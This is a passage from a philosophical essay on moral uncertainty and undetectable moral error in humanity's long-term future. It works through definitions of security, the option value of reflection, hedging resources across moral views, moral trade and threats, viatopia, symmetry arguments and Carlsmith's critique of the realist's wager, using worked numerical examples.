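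One reply is that a definition states what would make a claim true, and need not tell anyone how to find out whether it is true. Suppose that in Secret lock-in the inner core dies without telling anyone that the regime is permanent. The regime is still permanent, and its subjects are still victims of an existential catastrophe, even though nobody is left who could confirm it.

This reply shows that truth-based security makes sense and is hard to do without. The founders' 40% must be the probability that they are about to lose most of the possible value by the true standard, and someone who calls that condition meaningless can't assign it a probability. But the reply doesn't show that we should use the word "secure" for a condition that no one can confirm. It is useful to have a word for what inspection can establish. For example, we want to be able to call a bridge safe after inspecting it,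 even if no one has ruled out every possible error.

Credence-based security would be much easier to check. The settlers have 99% credence in B, so they multiply 0.99 by 0.9046, get about 90%, and call themselves secure. The traveler, with 10% credence in B, would put their chance at 9%, but the definition doesn't use her credences. The problem is that a civilization can then become more secure by becoming more dogmatic. If the founders had taken a pill that raised their credence in B from 60% to 99%, their figure would have risen from 54% to 90% without any change in what they built or how good it was.

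Greaves has a similar worry about relying on people's actual credences, since a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone despair of humanity's future even though nothing terrible has happened. She instead uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, which would rule out the pill. This avoids the problem of dogmatism, but the settlers can no longer check their security just by looking at what they believe. Greaves admits that limited creatures like us may find it hard to tell which probabilities the evidence supports. In the settlers' case, that depends on how much weight to give the intuition that varied lives are better, which is what they and the traveler disagree about.

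Reflection-based security looks like a compromise. Under this definition, a society that keeps slaves and has never thought about it is insecure, because a little reflection would reveal the error. An absolutely unrecognizable error doesn't make a civilization insecure. This seems reasonable to people who think it should be possible in principle to achieve security and know about it. Anti-realists who take moral truth to depend on ideal reflection could accept the definition without feeling it leaves anything out.

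Whether the settlers are secure under this definition depends on what "better reflection" means. If it means reflection that they would count as better, they are secure. If the traveler's reflection is better because she can appreciate a long life, they are insecure and cannot know it. Security is also hard to verify under this definition. The settlers could show that they were insecure by finding a grave error, but finding none for a billion years would not show that a better thinker would find none. For a realist, the boundary also seems arbitrary. Two civilizations could each have lost 93% of the possible value, and only one of them would be insecure, because some possible mind could explain its mistake.

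With the two-part report, nobody has to choose a boundary. The founders could say, "If we settle on B, we have about a 90% chance of avoiding later catastrophes, and a 40% chance of having already lost 93% of the possible value." An ordinary reader can understand this without deciding whether it adds up to "security". Arepo similarly argues that how good future lives will be and how many there will be are very different questions, and that we should ask them separately.

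The 40% is a statement of the founders' doubt. Nobody can verify it, but the founders can at least check that it matches the doubt they have. Reporting it separately also prevents the jump from 54% to 90% on the day they settle, because the moral risk stays in the report after they have chosen. Anyone who wants a single figure can still multiply the two parts, provided that the later risks are the same whichever view is true.

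As with credence-based security, the report's second figure, the moral risk, may shrink for bad reasons. The settlers would put it at 1%, and if they had taken the pill, they would not remember why it had ever been higher. But because the report lists the moral risk separately, a reader can see that it fell from 40% to 1% while the galaxies stayed the same, and can ask what the settlers learned in between. The report should therefore state whose credence it gives and when they held it, and keep the founders' original figure next to the settlers' own.

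## Whether an undetectable flaw can affect any decision

The founders can report a 40% chance that settling on B would be a disaster, but it isn't obvious what anyone should do with that figure. If A is true, the settlers will never have evidence that prompts them to correct their error, and they will fill the same galaxies with the same minds as if B were true. Such a flaw seems irrelevant to any decision, because planners could leave it out of every calculation and, as far as anyone could tell, nothing would go differently.

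This fairly describes the settlers, who are 99% sure of B and have finished building. But the founders haven't chosen yet, and they have doubts. People can suspect an error that they could never confirm, and that suspicion may be enough to change what they do.

### Acting on what nobody can know

Joseph Raz's account of reasons would turn the complaint about idleness into a principle. *Puzzle about Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion* explains that, on this account, a fact that counts in favor of an act is a reason for someone only if she can respond to it using her powers of reasoning. Otherwise the fact couldn't help explain what she did. If the settlers can't know that A is true, A gives them no reason, on this account, to make long, varied lives.

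John Hawthorne, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2022), grants for the sake of argument that a fact can be someone's reason only if she knows it, but he denies that unknowable facts are therefore irrelevant to what she does. She may know there is a significant chance that something is true, even if she can't know that it is. She can fear it, give it a fairly high credence and take precautions against it. The founders can't know that B is false, but they can know that it might be, and they can respond to that fact.

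Hawthorne also thinks it is very hard to avoid unknowable moral truths. Darryl is permitted to look away from his daughter for 1 second but not for 300, so by ordinary logic there is some number of seconds that is permissible when one second more is not. Nobody is in a position to know which number that is, so there is a moral truth about it that nobody can know. Unlike Suikkanen's argument, this one needs no assumptions about safety or margins for error. Philosophers who insist that moral truths must be knowable because they guide action would have to find the number or revise the rules of logic. Suikkanen mentions a milder option, that moral facts may guide action in general even if not every one of them does.

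Darryl still has to decide when to look back. Dunaway, in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017), outlines one attractive answer for such cases, which is to maximize expected moral value. Suppose that each second of looking away is worth 1, that acting impermissibly is worth −60, and that Darryl is sure 30 seconds are fine and 50 are not. Between those points, the chance that he has gone too far rises by 5 percentage points per second. Each extra second then adds 1, but the added risk lowers the expected value by 3, so he should look back after 30 seconds. His uncertainty about where the line is determines what he should do, even though he never learns where it is.

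Knowing that a question has no discoverable answer also affects how long it is worth thinking about. Hawthorne discusses a couple, imagined by Miriam Schoenfield, who agonize over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. If they know that the case is borderline, they know they won't find the answer, so Hawthorne sees less point in deliberating for long. He doesn't recommend indifference, since they can still be concerned that the act is wrong. Similarly, founders who became convinced that they couldn't work out whether to choose A or B would have little reason to spend a million years studying the question, though they would still have good reason to ask how to limit the damage if they chose badly.

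This reasoning treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather. Sepielli (2018) considers three worries about doing so. It may be unclear what it means to give a moral claim a probability between 0 and 1. We may be unable to compare value across moral theories. We may also be uncertain how to act under moral uncertainty, then uncertain how to act under that further uncertainty, perhaps without end. These worries are serious, but they apply equally to someone deciding whether to eat meat, so they give no special reason to ignore errors that nobody could detect.

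### Keeping options open

In 2013 Nick Bostrom argued that our understanding of value may be badly confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concluded that we should preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it. A later civilization with great powers and the wisdom to use them would have a better chance of creating a good future than we do, and an existential catastrophe would take that chance away. The argument is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing about what is valuable.

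But an option is worth something only if you might learn something before you have to use it. A student who postpones choosing a career for ten years gains from the delay if she finds out what she is good at, but loses the time if she learns nothing. Bostrom's argument likewise works only if there is a reasonable chance that a wiser humanity would recognize moral errors that we can't.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that reflection can reach the moral truth. A civilization that locks in a moral view now has a 0.3 chance of choosing correctly. Reflecting first raises that chance to 0.9 if the truth is reachable and leaves it at 0.3 if it isn't.

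| | Truth reachable | Truth unreachable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in now | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Reflect first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Reflecting doubles the chance of success, and the whole gain comes from the half of cases where the truth is reachable. In the other half, the open civilization does no better than the locked one, however long it reflects. It therefore has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of a permanent error that it will never detect. It also has a 0.05 chance of missing a truth it could have reached, though further reflection might still correct that error.

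Reflection also has costs, because stars burn out and disasters can strike while people are thinking. If r is the chance that the truth is reachable, reflecting first has a 0.3 + 0.6r chance of success. If waiting would forfeit a fraction x of the value at stake, it is worthwhile only when

(1 − x)(0.3 + 0.6r) > 0.3, or x < 2r / (1 + 2r).

If r is 0.5, the founders should be willing to lose up to half of everything to reflect first. If r is 0.1, they should give up no more than a sixth, and if r is 0, they should give up nothing. So two groups of founders who differ only about whether moral truth is within reach should make different decisions. How long each group should wait depends on the probability of a flaw, even though neither can ever identify the flaw it is worried about.

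The example assumes that reflection does no harm when the truth is out of reach, which may be too optimistic. The founder gave up her intuition about Variety by reasoning carefully, and if A is true, she would have done better to trust her first impression. If reflection always led away from truths it couldn't reach, the 0.3 chance of success in those cases would fall to 0. Reflecting first would then succeed with probability 0.9r, which is better than choosing immediately only if r is more than a third.

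The value of waiting also depends on who would do the reflecting. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, which focuses on views that prioritize preventing suffering, points out that long and careful reflection is only one possible outcome and perhaps not the most likely. The most worrying futures are those in which careful, well-intentioned people are not in charge. If there is an even chance that such people will be in charge, and the future is worthless otherwise, then waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, and it is no longer better than choosing now.

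These calculations treat every future as a complete success or a complete failure. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi reject an exclusive focus on existential risk, but explain that it would be justified if likely futures did divide this way. If a future can be partly right, a civilization can guard against error without anyone having to recognize the truth.

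### Dividing resources among rival views

Suppose the founders take five moral views seriously, with credences of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. They can give all the galaxies to the most likely view or divide them among all five. For simplicity, assume that under each view, a universe devoted entirely to that view has a value of 1, and galaxies devoted to the others have no value.

If value is linear in resources, giving a view a share s of the galaxies achieves a share s of the value that all of them would achieve under that view. Backing the most likely view then has an expected value of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for equal shares. Dividing the galaxies is a mistake here because every galaxy taken from the most likely view goes to one less likely to be right.

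The answer changes if value has diminishing returns. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that a fifth of the galaxies achieves about 45% of what all of them could. The best division is then proportional to the squares of the credences. These squares are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.225, so the shares are about 40%, 28%, 18%, 10% and 4%. The expected value is √0.225, or about 0.474.

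| Division | Value linear | Value grows with square root |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the likeliest view | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| In proportion to credence | 0.225 | 0.468 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.447 |
| In proportion to squared credence | 0.244 | 0.474 |

With square-root returns, even a crude policy of equal shares is nearly as good as the best division and much better than backing the favorite. It also yields 0.447 whichever of the five views is true, while backing the favorite leaves a 70% chance of getting nothing. Whether equal shares protect the founders from existential catastrophe depends on how large a loss counts as one. They would make a loss of 55% certain but rule out a loss of 90%.

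A hedge of this kind works just as well if the error is absolutely unrecognizable. Reflection helps only if people can come to recognize the truth, but a division of resources could protect value as long as the true view receives a share, because someone can build according to a true view that she believes by luck. It can't help with a view that nobody has thought of. If the founders put 0.2 on "none of these five" and scale down their other credences to match, every expected value in the table falls by a fifth and their best choice stays the same.

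The two strategies can also support each other. Before they start reflecting, the founders in the earlier example can calculate that whatever conclusion they reach will have a 0.60 chance of being right, assuming the conclusion gives no clue about whether the truth was reachable. Suppose a single rival view has the remaining 0.40 chance of being right. With square-root returns, the best division gives the conclusion about 69% of the galaxies and the rival about 31%, for an expected value of √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.72. The founders would have to commit to this division in advance, because by the end of their reflection they may be 99% sure of B, like the settlers, and see the rival's share as wasted.

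### Moral trade and threats

No one is likely to divide the universe's resources in proportion to credences in moral views, but something similar could happen if people with different views each controlled some resources and bargained with one another. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. They think trade between such a minority and everyone else is the most likely way to reach a near-best future.

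A small share of resources can get someone most of what they want if other people want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He might acquire most of them, because most collectors would rather have his money. MacAskill's short summary of the essay gives a moral example, in which environmentalists want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. Suppose each group starts with half of the Earth and half of a billion galaxies. If the environmentalists care only about the Earth, they can swap their galaxies for the utilitarians' half of the Earth, which gives each group practically all of what it wanted instead of half.

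Trade can limit the damage from an error that most people would never recognize, because nobody in this exchange has to discover who is right. But it requires someone who holds the true view and has something to offer. All the settlers hold B, so they have nobody to bargain with at home, and only the traveler could represent A.

Her prospects depend on what she brings. Suppose that identical lives have only a tiny advantage, as in MacAskill's comparison, and that the settlers value a galaxy of them at 100.1 and an equally populous galaxy of varied lives at 100. Variety would then cost them only 0.1 per galaxy, while the traveler thinks it would make an enormous difference. Yet she can't buy it with galaxies of her own, because the settlers are impartial and already count the happy lives she makes there. If she brought a technique that made every mind 1% happier, however, she could offer it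 on condition that they make their minds different from one another, and both sides would be delighted. (She would still have to negotiate about length.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Such compromises are harder when both views are linear in resources and the best use of those resources is very specific under each view. People with similar views may have less to trade than people with different ones. Two people who value worship but honor different gods want the same temples for incompatible purposes, and either might bargain more easily with someone who cares about forests.

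If trade can't help linear views much, the fraction of possible value achieved under the correct one will roughly match the share of resources its supporters start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in N people are altruistic, altruists make up about 10 in N of those whose preferences are roughly linear. With one altruist per thousand people, the correct view's supporters would be about 1% of that group even if all the altruists agreed about what is best. Some other views can be fully satisfied with far fewer resources. In the example with five views, suppose that the most likely view is linear and that the least likely can be fully satisfied with 1% of the galaxies. Using 1% for the least likely view lowers the expected contribution of the most likely one from 0.30 to 0.297 and adds 0.10, for a total of 0.397. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend making sure that easily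 satisfied views are satisfied.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob may end up worse off by his own standard than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Threats that people carry out are especially destructive if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose one unit of resources used for harm cancels ten units used for good. If people use 5% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good, the net result is 95 − 50 = 45% of what was possible. If they use 10%, it is 90 − 100 = −10%, which is worse than an empty universe.

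People with the correct view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether different groups could agree on a stable legal system that would prevent this. They think that if such a system were possible, trade would fall well short of a mostly great future only on linear views.

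Trade can also fail under majority rule, because most people could ban something that they hardly care about but a minority values above everything else. MacAskill compares this to rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best goods money can buy. Concentrated power is a danger too, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view. If each powerful person has an independent 1% chance of holding it, the chance that at least one does is 63% among a hundred such people, but only 1% with a lone dictator.

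MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be. In an earlier book he put it below 1%, and the prospect of partial agreement combined with trade is a large part of why he became more optimistic.

### Aiming for a waystation

Founders who wanted to both reflect and hedge would need a society that makes both possible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a stage in which a society is not yet ideal but is on track to reach a near-best future, even if nobody knows yet what such a future would look like. He proposes it as a goal for the transition to superintelligent AI. The Long Reflection is one version, but there could be others.

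MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it, which has gone badly because each generation's utopias tend to horrify later ones. He also thinks that dealing with urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since society may face many huge problems at once and need some way to rank them. People can often identify a good waystation without knowing their destination. For instance, lost hikers may know that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

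The comparison holds only if the destination is visible from higher ground. John Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have such goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He would add conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. The founders could have had all of these and still settled on B. Their society would then not have been a viatopia by MacAskill's definition, because it was not on track for a near-best future, but nobody in it could have known this.

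Some items on his provisional list help even if no one can find the truth. Gains from trade are the clearest case, since they can benefit a minority view that everyone else rejects. But items on the list may also conflict. If better arguments win and the better-looking arguments favor B, A will gradually lose its supporters through public debate, and nobody will be left to trade on its behalf. A society that took undetectable error seriously might let debate change people's minds while guaranteeing some territory to views that lose. It would have to make this guarantee before it knew which views would lose.

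MacAskill also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This is a form of lock-in that protects disagreement. Permanent guarantees could also go wrong, for example by reserving galaxies for a view whose followers torture the inhabitants. The case for a reserve is therefore strongest for views that other people consider wasteful rather than terrible.

### Values that might cancel out

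Someone could object that these precautions consider only the errors we happen to have thought of, and that every hidden value has an opposite. Variety, for example, might be good or bad in a way that nobody will ever be able to confirm. If the two possibilities are equally likely and equally important, their contributions to expected value, p × v and p × (−v), sum to zero. On this "symmetry argument", unknowable values cancel out, and we should decide as if there were none.

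This is a good answer to some strange proposals. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* imagines an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" that might do vastly more good than anything else if you prayed to it. Even a tiny probability of a large enough benefit seems to make praying the best choice. But a square circle that does equally vast harm when people pray to it is no less plausible, so together the two possibilities give no reason to pray or not to pray.

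The symmetry fails when one possibility is more plausible beforehand than its opposite. Most people find it at least somewhat plausible that varied lives make a better future than endless copies of one life. Hardly anyone thinks that variety is bad in itself. If the founders give these claims credences of 0.40 and 0.01, and each would change the future's value by the same amount v if true, the expected value favors variety by 0.39v. The founders can reasonably favor variety even if neither claim is knowable. Similarly, Darryl can't know where the last permissible second falls, but he can be more confident that 35 seconds are permissible than that 45 are.

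Our sense of what is plausible comes from the same intuitions that might be leading us astray, which may be a reason to hold less extreme credences. But making the credences equal would also be a substantive moral opinion, that the case for variety is no stronger than the case against it. It would commit us to treating kindness and cruelty alike, as long as we allowed that the truth about them might be hidden. Chappell's reasons for ruling out absurd values would apply here too.

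Equal credences also depend on how we list the possibilities, even though changing the list changes nothing about morality. If the list is "variety is good" and "variety is bad", each gets a half. If we add "variety makes no difference", each gets a third. If we then divide "variety is good" into "variety within a life is good" and "variety between lives is good", the chance that some kind of variety is good rises to a half again, while the chance that variety is bad falls to a quarter.

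The symmetry argument is much stronger for values that nobody can describe. A founder may suspect that there is some good that no human concept comes close to, but she has no idea whether long lives or brief ones would contain more of it. She might try to improve the odds by creating as many kinds of life as possible, but this would make her more likely to create some unknown evil as well as the unknown good. Unless someone might eventually learn to recognize such values, they can't affect any decision. A is different because anyone can understand it, whether or not it is possible to know that it is true.

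### The realist's wager

Some philosophers would give moral realism much more weight in decisions than its probability alone suggests. They think that if no moral facts exist independently of us, little or nothing matters, so we lose little or nothing by ignoring that possibility. Derek Parfit, whom Carlsmith quotes, wrote that if all facts were natural facts, he and other moral theorists "would have wasted much of our lives". Even someone who thinks realism is probably false might therefore act as if it were true. If this wager is sound, errors that are possible only if realism is true could dominate the founders' decision despite being unlikely.

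In *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (2022), an essay on the EA Forum, Carlsmith tests this reasoning with a thought experiment about an angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics. She will give you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, but will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Someone who gives this realism a 1% chance and thinks nothing matters if it is false should value the offer at a dollar and accept it. Carlsmith thinks you should obviously refuse.

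A less extreme wagerer might allow some chance that things matter in a purely natural world. Suppose she assigns a probability of 10% to non-naturalist realism, 1% to a natural world in which things matter, and 89% to nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters. Martha now offers her two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. If she counts only lives that matter, the red button is worth 0.10 × 1 and the blue one 0.01 × N, so she should be indifferent when N is 10. But when N is 10, the blue button saves nine lives in expectation, while the red one saves only a tenth of a life.

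The gap widens if she thinks things matter ten times as much when realism is true, since N then has to reach 100 before she is indifferent. Carlsmith adds that if we give theories extra weight for the kind of importance things would have if they were true, non-naturalist realism may not get the most weight. The commands of a God who created everything might have more authority than abstract moral facts, and someone can always invent a deity who claims still more. He doesn't reject such adjustments altogether, but asks people who favor them to check which buttons they would really press.

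Carlsmith's deeper objection is that people can care about things even if nihilism is true. Nihilism does not imply that anyone should be indifferent, because it does not imply that anyone should do anything. He compares three tribes descended from worshippers of the god Galumph, all of whom protect the same style of temple. One tribe thinks that Galumph floats undetectably above the temples, another thinks that Galumph is the temples, and another has stopped believing in Galumph but loves the temples anyway. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to one temple in each of the believing tribes and burn all thousand of the unbelievers' temples. If the tribes agree to count only what protects Galumph, they should accept. The unbelievers could reasonably object to counting that way, because it gives no weight to the temples they love.

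A wagerer can answer that the unbelievers' love has no justification, and that a decision should respond to what is worth protecting. This answer doesn't seem to be enough. The lack of justification may explain why their love gives nobody else a reason, but the person deciding about Martha's offer is also the person who would burn, and she may care about that in every world where it happens. The wager is most persuasive to people who would be completely indifferent if realism were false, and Carlsmith grants that they would do better to accept it than to give up on everything.

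Even if the wager worked, it would not tell the founders which future to choose. Both A and B could be true independently of what anyone thinks, so assuming realism doesn't favor either. The assumption could still affect their choice if their moral views depend on their metaethics, as Carlsmith notes people's views may. Suppose a founder has 25% credence in realism. She would be 80% confident of B if realism were true, because she expects an independent moral truth to be simple and impartial, and 40% confident otherwise. Her overall confidence in B is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If she acted as if realism were certain, she would treat B as 80% likely and might settle at once. The wager could therefore lead her to take less care to avoid permanent error, even though it is a wager on the theory that makes such error possible.

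MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a related wager on convergence. They compare a world where humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly agree on what is good, despite their different starting points, with one where such agreement almost never happens. In the second world, the obvious strategy is to seek power for yourself, but increasing your share of the world's power a hundredfold from one billionth might improve the future by only one part in a million. If broad convergence is likely, the future already has a good chance of being valuable. Suppose it would achieve 10% of its potential if humanity survived. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then do as much good as that hundredfold gain in power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted her life to the problem could do better. They conclude that we should act much more on the assumption that broad convergence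 is possible.

This is more reasonable than the realist's wager, because it relies mainly on where our efforts would make the most difference. (MacAskill adds, more tentatively, that he would also care more about what happened in such a world.) But it has to remain a rule about where to direct effort. In the example about waiting, if the odds are even that reflection can reach the truth, the founders should give up at most half of the future's value for the chance to reflect. If they assumed that it certainly could, they would give up as much as two thirds. They would also be too confident in their conclusions and see less reason to set aside galaxies for the views they had rejected.
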